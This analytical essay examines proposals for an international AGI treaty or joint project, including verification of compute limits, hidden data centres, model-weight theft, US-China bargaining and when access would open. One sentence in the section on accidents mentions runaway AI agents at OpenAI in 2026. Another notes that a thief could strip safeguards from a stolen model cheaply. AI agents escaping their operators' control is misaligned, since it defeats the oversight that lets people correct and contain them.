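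A government that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and once the Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. However, the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Like the Soviet veto in 1946, this veto may matter less than it seems, because using it would be strong evidence of cheating and the other side could act on that evidence. Removing the suspected country's vote would still be an easy way to improve the draft.

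Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so their thresholds are guesses. A new kind of AI that needed little compute would escape the system almost entirely. The monitoring powers could help an authoritarian government, and inspections could leak secrets. Leaders might also fear a secret project enough to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. Governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

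In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still call the plan technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. That is harder to accept than when they first wrote it, because AI now does a substantial share of AI research. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could advance AI much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now inspectors would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of new ones.

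### What this would add to a joint project

MAGIC's members would be responsible for checking each other, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how. MacAskill's treaty requires outsiders to have "verifiably" kept to the limit, but it also does not specify a method. The MIRI draft could supply most of what both plans lack, including the register, the tracking of new chips and the inspections.

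Members could also use the register to govern the project itself. If it listed the project's data centres, they could see how much compute each training run used, and inspectors from several countries could refuse permission for the next one. This would prevent the United States from deciding alone when to train a larger system, as it could under MacAskill's plan.

But enforcement is harder with a joint project than with a halt. Under the MIRI plan, nobody trains a model much stronger than existing ones, so there is no such model to steal, and the restricted research stops everywhere. A joint project would continue that research, and its staff would know the results. Scher and colleagues consider such a project only for later, suggesting that a globally monitored one could be among the conditions for lifting their restrictions.

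### What inspectors can verify now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after about five years of serious effort. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and armed forces that use AI for secret work.

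| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very little | To a limited degree |

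A joint project needs both the first row and the third. Governments could verify their partnership now, since each can see what happens to the money and chips it contributes, but they could not yet verify the ban on everyone else. This seems to contradict the claim that the MIRI plan would work today, mostly because the two groups differ on what they expect governments to tolerate. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors beside the chips and switching off whatever they cannot check, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that countries with military secrets might accept.

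Hardware would take up much of the five years. New security features built into AI chips would take years to design and more years to spread, and the chips are so complex that no country could easily prove that its rival had not hidden something in them. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, for example in the network equipment. These devices can use older, simpler chips that both sides could inspect or make together, and a focused effort might produce the devices in months.

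Research in 2026 has moved in this direction. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) showed on a single chip that an external current sensor can flag undeclared training if the operator has not corrupted the recordings of permitted work that the check relies on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers whole clusters and focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world.

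These are experiments and designs, but a treaty would need working equipment in thousands of buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks the available mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as hardware off-switches and on-chip meters that count operations, are still in research and development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, more testing, and work with officials and industry.

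### A hidden data centre

A government could cheat by building a data centre and leaving it off the register. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two proposed limits. It uses the MIRI draft's assumptions, under which each chip is about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier FLOP example because it calculates with less precise numbers. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

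| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

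Satellites can reliably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. This figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealment of even 100,000 chips. Inspectors could not search at random, because there may be anywhere from about 1,300 to 30,000 data centres in the world that draw more than a megawatt, and the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. They would need leads from spies, sales records or employees, which is why the draft offers whistleblowers asylum.

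The lower limit is harder to enforce perfectly but gives more warning of a secret attempt to build AGI. It is harder to enforce because, as the table shows, a site small enough to hide could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a day but would need years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. If a dangerous system takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips needs 3.2 years to build one under either treaty. Under the lower limit, the cluster would be breaking the law for almost all of that time, and anyone who discovered it could act. Under the higher limit, inspectors who found it in its second year would find nothing illegal about the training run.

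A secret site also needs chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines whether regulators could enforce export controls using technology that shows where a chip is. Such technology would help most with future chips, but a treaty signed today would begin with a large stock that nobody has counted.

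### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could instead divide a training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. The MIRI draft addresses this with a rule that chips working on the same job count as one cluster, wherever they are. But the rule is useful only if inspectors can tell that the sites are connected.

Suppose someone links 1,000 sites with 16 H100s each. If distance did not reduce efficiency, a training run across them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 18 hours and 10<sup>27</sup> in two years. If slow connections cut the chips to a tenth of their usual speed, the times would be about a week and 20 years. The efficiency lost over long distances therefore matters a great deal. Harack and colleagues assume that the loss will be small, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and colleagues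 would ban research into improving such training.

Using more sites gives investigators more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 0.5 percent chance of discovery in a year, they would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>) of finding at least one of 1,000. But a lone cluster of 16 chips is legal under the MIRI draft, so an inspector might find one and see nothing wrong. Tracking purchases looks more promising. The operation needs 16,000 chips, worth about $500 million at 2025 prices, and a buyer would struggle to collect that many unnoticed if governments recorded every new chip from the factory onwards. The smuggled and untraced chips already in circulation are again the weak point.

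### Theft of the project's weights

Someone who steals the finished model does not need to train one, and the owner may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. MacAskill's treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even through "state-level cyberattacks", but does not specify how to achieve this.

A thief could also change the model. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could do 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training in about 73 days. That is the most further training the draft allows on an old model, and removing safeguards may take far less compute.

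Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which requires more invasive inspection. A joint project would create such a system, so keeping others from having AGI would depend as much on the project's security as on inspecting outsiders. The chip register would still help after a theft, because a thief with a few hundred hidden chips could run far fewer copies of the model than the project can. That would limit how fast the copies could do research or attack computer networks. But a single copy may be enough for some dangers, such as helping someone design a disease.

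### Inspection and secrets

Inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating usually expose other information too. A data centre may hold a company's training methods, its customers' private data and an army's plans on the same kind of chip. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have access to the code and data of every monitored training run. They could not remove storage devices, but they could remember what they read. The register would also list the location of every important cluster, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. Stalin's government objected to a survey of its uranium for much the same reason.

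Arms control has dealt with milder versions of this problem. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles as they left but could not go inside. Monitoring from outside is enough to detect missiles, but at an AI facility it would reveal only power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need more than that.

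Harack and colleagues propose that computers, rather than people, inspect a data centre's work. As the data centre runs, a trusted device produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the programs and data that pass through it. The code reveals nothing about the programs or data, but changing them would change the code. The operator later sends the full record, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Machines there check that the record matches the code, run tests agreed in advance, and report only whether the work followed the rules.

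If it worked, this would remove most of the conflict. But both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the neutral data centre, which would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world and be a target for intelligence services. The method also only works if the devices capture all the traffic, so inspectors would still have to enter the building to look for hidden cables. The MIRI draft suggests using more automated checks at sensitive military sites and giving inspectors less physical access to them. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would reduce scrutiny of the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project.

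### Penalties and open defiance

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with penalties such as sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these fail, or there is no time for them, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The threat of attack might deter a small country. But a nuclear power is unlikely to keep a promise not to respond to an attack on its own soil, so the threat is weakest against the two countries best able to build AGI.

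There may also be little time to act. A government could openly break the agreement, expel the inspectors and take over its declared data centres. With a million H100s, it would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 12 days. The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, and sanctions usually take months to have much effect. A country can also leave lawfully by giving a year's notice and handing over or destroying its large clusters. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

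They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, including switches that let each side shut down the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The licence seems better because the chips stop by default, so nobody has to order an attack. But it depends on secure hardware that does not yet exist.

### Shutting outsiders out or giving them a share

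Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that never join. They could also bar those countries from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. MAGIC would use similar export controls. Under MacAskill's treaty, non-members in good standing would get more than their share of the profits. They could also buy access to the project's released models and trade in AI products, but only members could buy frontier chips. The project would cut other non-members off from all AI-related trade.

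Some algebra helps to compare the two approaches. Suppose a country would gain *G* by secretly building AGI, and inspectors would catch it with probability *d*. If they catch it, it suffers a penalty *P* and loses benefits worth *B* that it was getting for good behaviour. If they don't, it keeps the benefits as well as the gain. Cheating does not pay if

*d*(*P* + *B*) > (1 − *d*)*G*.

A benefit that the project can withdraw therefore deters cheating as much as a penalty of the same size, which is useful when the country is too powerful to punish. Better detection also reduces the penalties and benefits the project needs. If *G* is 100, the penalty and lost benefits must together exceed 100 when inspectors catch half of all cheats, but only about 11 when they catch nine in ten.

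Once a country is completely excluded, only force can threaten it with further loss. Exclusion can still work by denying the country the means to cheat, because most countries cannot make advanced chips. But China has a growing chip industry, so a trade ban would slow it down without stopping it. Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making China one of the treaty's two leaders. MacAskill's project would start without China, and would have to offer it enough that it agreed to stay below the limit and admit inspectors, even though the United States held most of the votes.

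## Why governments and companies might join or refuse

How much a project would have to offer China depends on what China expects to get by carrying on alone, and the same goes for every other party. A simple bargaining model makes the comparison. Suppose two countries can either race to AGI or build it together. Each values an AGI of its own at 1, and considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, so both of those count as 0. Let *w* be a country's estimate of its chance of winning, *r* the chance that a race ends in disaster, and *j* the chance that a joint project does. Racing is worth *w*(1 − *r*), and joining in return for a share *s* of the benefits is worth *s*(1 − *j*). The country should join if

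*s* > *w*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *j*).

Suppose *r* is 30 percent and *j* is 10 percent. If the United States thinks it has a two in three chance of winning and China thinks it has a one in three chance, they need shares of about 52 and 26 percent. These add up to 78 percent, so a deal is possible. But if American leaders put their chances at 80 percent and Chinese leaders put theirs at 50, they need about 62 and 39 percent, and no division can satisfy both. A deal is also impossible if leaders think a joint project is no safer than a race, because there is then no gain to divide. So a government may refuse because it is overconfident about winning or doesn't think a joint project is safer, even if it trusts the others to deliver the shares they promise.

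### The United States wants a lead and a free hand

The United States would give up more than any other country, since it has most of the leading companies and most of the computing power. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish agency Anadolu's report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". Under either wording, his objection would cover a treaty that bans large training runs, since it would be both strict and international.

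In the same speech, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. A leader who believes this sees little safety benefit in a joint project. Trump's government calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, but this doesn't mean it expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

Yet the US government restricts frontier AI when it can decide case by case. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department froze Anthropic's two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an analysis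 that calls the result a licensing system in practice. A joint project would replace some of this discretion with votes. Under MacAskill's main plan, the United States would need five other founders to agree before the project deployed a model.

The armed forces have their own reasons to object. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a June memorandum that tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and allied governments with a say over deployment could hinder this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

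### What allies could offer, and what they could threaten

In a piece Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill argues that allies could make sharing worthwhile through inducements and threats. Other countries would share the cost and send researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country become dominant. They would also give the project priority for chips and press manufacturers to expand. He thinks the best American researchers might be more willing to join, and to accept strict security, if the project had international checks.

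Cost-sharing would save the American government money compared with funding a project alone, but not compared with the present arrangement, in which private investors pay for training runs. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members paid in proportion to their equity, the United States would contribute $520 billion and the eight other founders $150 billion in total. The American government would get equity in return for its contribution.

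Secure chip supply is worth more, but the United States already has much of it. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines (the machines that print chips) to China, largely because of American pressure. Allies could offer more factories and binding commitments, but their loyalty would not be a new offer because Washington already takes it for granted.

That leaves the threats. The judgements in the last column are rough, and assume that leaders think about AI much as they do now.

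| Threat | Who could make it | How soon it would hurt the US | Credible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold high-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Months | Barely, since it relies on American troops |
| Withhold lithography machines | Netherlands | Years, since existing factories keep running | Barely |
| Sell to China instead | Either of them | Years | No |
| Stop citizens working on American projects | Any ally | Slowly | No, since the researchers can stay abroad |
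| Close markets to American AI | Europe above all | Months | Somewhat, at a high cost to its own firms |
| Build a rival AGI programme | A group of allies | Years | Not yet, for lack of compute |
| Attack data centres | A nuclear-armed rival | At once | Not from an ally |

MacAskill admits that many of these are very unlikely now. But he argues that countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and superintelligence might follow soon after, because they would then risk losing all their power.

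A government's threat to withhold technology is more credible if it thinks AGI may arrive soon. Suppose the Netherlands threatens to stop selling lithography machines unless it gets a real say over AGI. Carrying out the threat would do the country 2 units of harm, through lost business and American retaliation, and would have a one in five chance of working. Being shut out of an American AGI would do it 100 units of harm. If the Dutch government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AGI arrives soon, the expected benefit of carrying out the threat is only 0.01 × 0.2 × 100, or 0.2 units, and nobody need take the threat seriously. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, the expected benefit is 6 units, three times the harm from carrying out the threat.

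If American leaders also expected an intelligence explosion, they would value control of it far more, so they would accept more punishment before sharing that control. They could also wait out a slow threat. A ban on lithography machines that takes three years to take effect is useless against a country that expects AGI within one year, so allies would have to act well before the danger was obvious.

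MacAskill partly answers this by asking little of the United States, which would keep control of most decisions, so the threats might not have to be very credible. That is probably right, but it limits what allies can win. They have enough leverage to get seats on the board and a share of the profits. Getting a real veto over a country that thinks it is about to build AGI would take much more. They would also need to bargain together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, because Washington could otherwise make a separate deal with whichever ally was most exposed. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very big change, comparable to electricity, than to expect an intelligence explosion. In that case, cost-sharing would matter relatively more to them, and most of the threats would matter very little.

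### China talks about control and builds its own supply

Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to endorse international cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi had proposed in September that they work together to prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account of the talks cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). These statements commit China to very little, but they would make it awkward for China to refuse outright to negotiate.

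Whether China would accept a limit near today's frontier depends on whether it expects to catch up. If it does, a freeze would hold it in second place, but if it expects American chips to widen the gap, a freeze is attractive. Bessent said that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". But he said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply. A government willing to accept worse chips to gain independence won't easily agree to rely on a project whose contractors and hardware are mostly American.

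China is also tightening control of its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the controls would apply to running a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

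A shared laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib propose would need Chinese researchers to hand over methods that might well be on China's export-control list. Beijing could license those methods, so the controls would not block a project it wanted. The controls also give Beijing the legal means to stop Chinese companies from exporting dangerous models, which a treaty would need.

MacAskill's plan, by contrast, offers China too little. As a country in good standing, China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity. Even if it bought every share on sale, it would reach about 24 percent, just short of the 26 percent it needs in the example above. A two-thirds vote could also deny it membership. Countries with more pessimistic leaders might settle for less, but China would be accepting inspectors in return for a stake too small to block any decision by itself. On ordinary decisions, the United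 States could outvote China without help, and on major ones it could do so together with all eight other founders.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began talking about it again in 2026. Trump brought up AI safeguards and sales of H200 chips in Beijing in May 2026, but The Next Web called his account of the talks more a "procedural signal" than an AI policy. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged.

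The United States and China took more definite steps in September. Officials held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House had said the leaders agreed on the American term.

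Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November round was still due. Nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

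The leaders then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described the new agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and twice as covering only major operations, and he mentioned no way to check it. He also said it was unrelated to the competition over AI, which would continue.

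Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen, a consultant at the Washington-based Asia Group, as saying that farm trade was a much easier subject for the two countries than AI or chips. The countries extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

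A warning channel between two governments is worth having, because a runaway system could cross a border in minutes and either government might mistake it for an attack. The channel could also give officials practice at handling AI secrets with each other. But both governments can keep it open while developing AI as fast as they like, so we can learn little from it about whether they would accept a limit.

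### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries would give up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, because they weren't planning to train any. In return, MacAskill's treaty offers countries in good standing benefits including a share of the profits and access to the project's models.

The money would matter much more to some countries than to others. Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified. The 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing would be $100 billion, with half divided equally between countries and half by population. Nigeria would receive about $1.7 billion, or $7 a person. An island state with 100,000 people would receive more than $2,500 a person. The formula would win over many small governments cheaply but do less for the large, poor countries whose populations have most at stake.

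They would also lose a source of new models that they can run themselves. Anyone can now download Chinese models that trail the frontier by only some months, then adapt and run them without asking a foreign supplier. During a closed phase, those models would remain available, but no better ones would be released, and a country that depended on the project's service would have to stay on good terms with the project's voting members. If China stayed outside the project and kept publishing models, many governments might prefer those models to a dividend from the project.

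Governments' agreement matters for enforcement because computing power can be located anywhere. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports, for example, that the November chip rules aim to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. A country with cheap electricity and few inspectors could earn a good deal by renting machines to a developer that wanted to get around a treaty, so the project would have to offer that country more than it could earn in rent.

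### What the companies would lose

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Investors who pay that price expect large future profits, many of them presumably from systems stronger than today's, and a joint project would take away the business of selling those systems.

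MacAskill's plan offers leading companies compensation through contracts with the project and shares in it. Suppose 60 percent of a $1.75 trillion company's value, or $1.05 trillion, comes from models it would no longer be allowed to build and sell for itself. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit, it would need contracts that earned $52.5 billion in profit a year to replace that value. At a 10 percent profit margin, the project would have to pay it $525 billion a year. Five American technology giants had together committed a little over $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, according to The Next Web. If the company instead received 5 percent of the project's equity, the whole project would have to be worth $21 trillion to make up the loss.

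A monopoly on AGI might be worth sums this large. But a company would exchange a business it runs for non-voting shares in one that governments run. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote which contractors to use and whether any private company could commercialise the project's models. A company that was not chosen as a contractor would be shut out of frontier training and might lose its researchers to the winner. Google could fall back on search and advertising, but Anthropic and OpenAI have little besides their models. Petitions for a slower pace suggest that some employees would welcome the change, but shareholders have less reason to.

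Contractors would also have to accept the government's terms of use. After Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). June's military memorandum reduced vendors' freedom to interrupt or change their services during national security work. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links this restriction to the Anthropic dispute. A company worried about misuse could reasonably prefer to work for several governments instead of one, if the others had a real say.

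If companies refuse to join, the US government can ban large training runs if Congress passes a law, but taking over a company's models and staff is harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. The researchers could also resign, taking with them much of the knowledge the project needs.

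Competition law would complicate a private version of the project more than a public one, so it would be a poor excuse for a company to oppose a government project. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so laboratories that merged their AGI work or jointly promised to stop could face lawsuits. Congress has made exceptions, including a law that has courts weigh the benefits of a research joint venture and spares the partners triple damages if they register it. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence when they cooperate under an agreement that the government sponsors. European law allows some cooperation that benefits consumers. None of these exceptions would let the partners forbid other companies to compete, so exclusivity would need new legislation in every member country.

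### What rivals can share without handing over capability

Mistrust affects even cooperation that falls far short of building AGI together. In April 2025, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which safety research the United States and China could do together without giving away too much. They consider four dangers:

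- The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the leader.
- It might expose secrets.
- It might give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

Safety research is often hard for rival countries to share. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved but also more useful, so a country that shares such a method may strengthen its rival. Tests for whether a model could help make biological weapons are also hard to share, because a good test contains information that governments want to keep secret.

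Bucknall and colleagues find verification methods and shared protocols the most promising areas for cooperation between rivals. This makes sense because a device that measures what a data centre is doing doesn't make any model more capable, and both sides have to understand it before they will trust it. There are Cold War precedents. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests to compare methods of verification. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, using agreed sensors that the host could inspect before take-off. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. American officials could explain early permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union because the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

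University researchers still cooperate a good deal across borders. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, and governments have cooperated much less than academics.

A joint project would do almost everything that Bucknall and colleagues advise rivals to be careful about. Its members would deliberately advance the frontier and share their methods with each other. If every capable country belonged and stayed, the second danger would shrink, because no country would gain on another. But a country that later left would keep what it had learned. Work on verification would avoid this problem and would be useful whether the two governments eventually chose a joint project,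 a limit on training or neither.

### Accidents and public opinion

A serious accident is the event most likely to change these calculations. If American and Chinese leaders in the opening example came to think a race had a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, the shares they needed would fall from 62 and 39 percent to 44 and 28 percent. They could then make a deal even if both were still overconfident about winning.

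But an accident could make the two governments more afraid of each other rather than of the technology. Bessent responded to attacks that used Chinese models by arguing for a longer American lead. An accident at home that no foreign rival caused would make a better case for restraint, but OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026 were such an accident and led only to a pause at one company. Persuading a government to share control would probably take a much worse accident.

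Public opinion already favours slowing down. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64 percent of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought progress was too slow. Bipartisan support matters because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although presidents can often use agreements that need only an ordinary law. The Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections may also make Congress more willing to challenge Trump on AI.

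Voters who want slower AI have not asked for an international monopoly on AGI. They might prefer stricter rules at home, and many would dislike a project that spent public money on training runs several times larger than today's. A joint project would appeal to them only if its founders could show that it would go slower than the companies do now, but MacAskill expects his version to bring AGI sooner.

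He thinks people should work out the details of an international project now, in case an event suddenly makes leaders want one, so his argument doesn't rely on opinion changing gradually. The Baruch Plan is a reason to take this seriously, since American officials wrote it in a few months, after the bomb already existed, and left the hardest concessions until last.

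## When and how access would open

Ending the closed phase is the concession most likely to come last in an AGI treaty. Until then, members restrict both building AGI outside the project and using what the project has built. These restrictions don't have to end together. The project could sell its AGI to everyone while still banning rivals, which would widen access but make the monopoly permanent. Lifting the ban while access was still narrow would restart the race to build AGI.

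It is safer to open access to the project's AGI before lifting the ban on other developers building their own. Tests of the project's system can justify letting people use it, but they reveal little about systems that others might build. Lifting the ban would also require a method of control that every capable developer could follow, or defences strong enough to cope with those that didn't.

### Four kinds of opening condition

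A treaty could open access when the project meets a safety standard, when members vote for it, on a fixed date, or when outsiders catch up.

| Condition | Who could block opening | Who could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Assessors, or anyone entitled to demand more evidence | Whoever writes the standard or designs the tests |
| Vote | Any group large enough to deny a majority | Members that trade votes for favours, or call votes until one passes |
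| Fixed date | Members with enough votes to amend the treaty | Members that stall until the date, or whoever decides when the clock starts |
| Outsiders catch up | Nobody in the project, if the rule is automatic | An outsider that cheats, or a member that exaggerates a rival's progress |

Votes are flexible, but they suit irreversible decisions badly because supporters have to win only once. Suppose members vote every month on whether to publish the model weights, and each vote has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. Over two years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71 percent. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring two successful votes six months apart. A single vote is less worrying for a reversible decision, because members can correct a mistake at the next meeting.

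A fixed date for opening access is the easiest promise for outsiders to hold the project to. But anyone choosing the date today would be guessing how long safety research and defences will take. Members that mainly want access would also have less reason to fund this work if the project had to open on that date whether or not the work was finished.

A rule of publishing the project's weights once outsiders catch up makes sense if anyone can already download a comparable model, because withholding the project's model then protects nobody. It makes much less sense if the only outsider to catch up is a hostile government, since publishing would give AGI to everyone else as well. A rival's progress is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but not to publish the weights. The rule would also reward cheating, because an excluded country could force the project to publish by building an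 illegal system.

A safety standard comes closest to what people want to know before access opens, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet.

### The rules in MAGIC and the draft treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, propose that MAGIC meet a safety standard before building more capable models. The laboratory would start by experimenting with the largest existing models and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Once it had a provably safe model as capable as existing ones, it would slowly make its models more capable. Without such a proof, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

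This rule keeps the project closed until somebody produces a proof, which may never happen. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs, though they think such designs are possible in theory. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities. They use this remark to criticise today's models, but it also applies to their own plan, because a proof before release would have to cover behaviour that developers now find only afterwards.

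The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published, relies mostly on votes to decide when access opens. Deploying a model, releasing its weights and letting a private company commercialise the project's technology are all major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. If members can't agree, the project stays closed. The high threshold protects against a rash release, but it also lets the United States block any of these steps with its 52 percent of the equity.

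The treaty's definitions further restrict how access could open. The project is supposed to build secure AGI, defined in part as a model that nobody could realistically alter to make unsafe. With present methods, no published model would meet this definition. The treaty therefore includes a procedure for publishing weights, but its aim seems to rule out using it.

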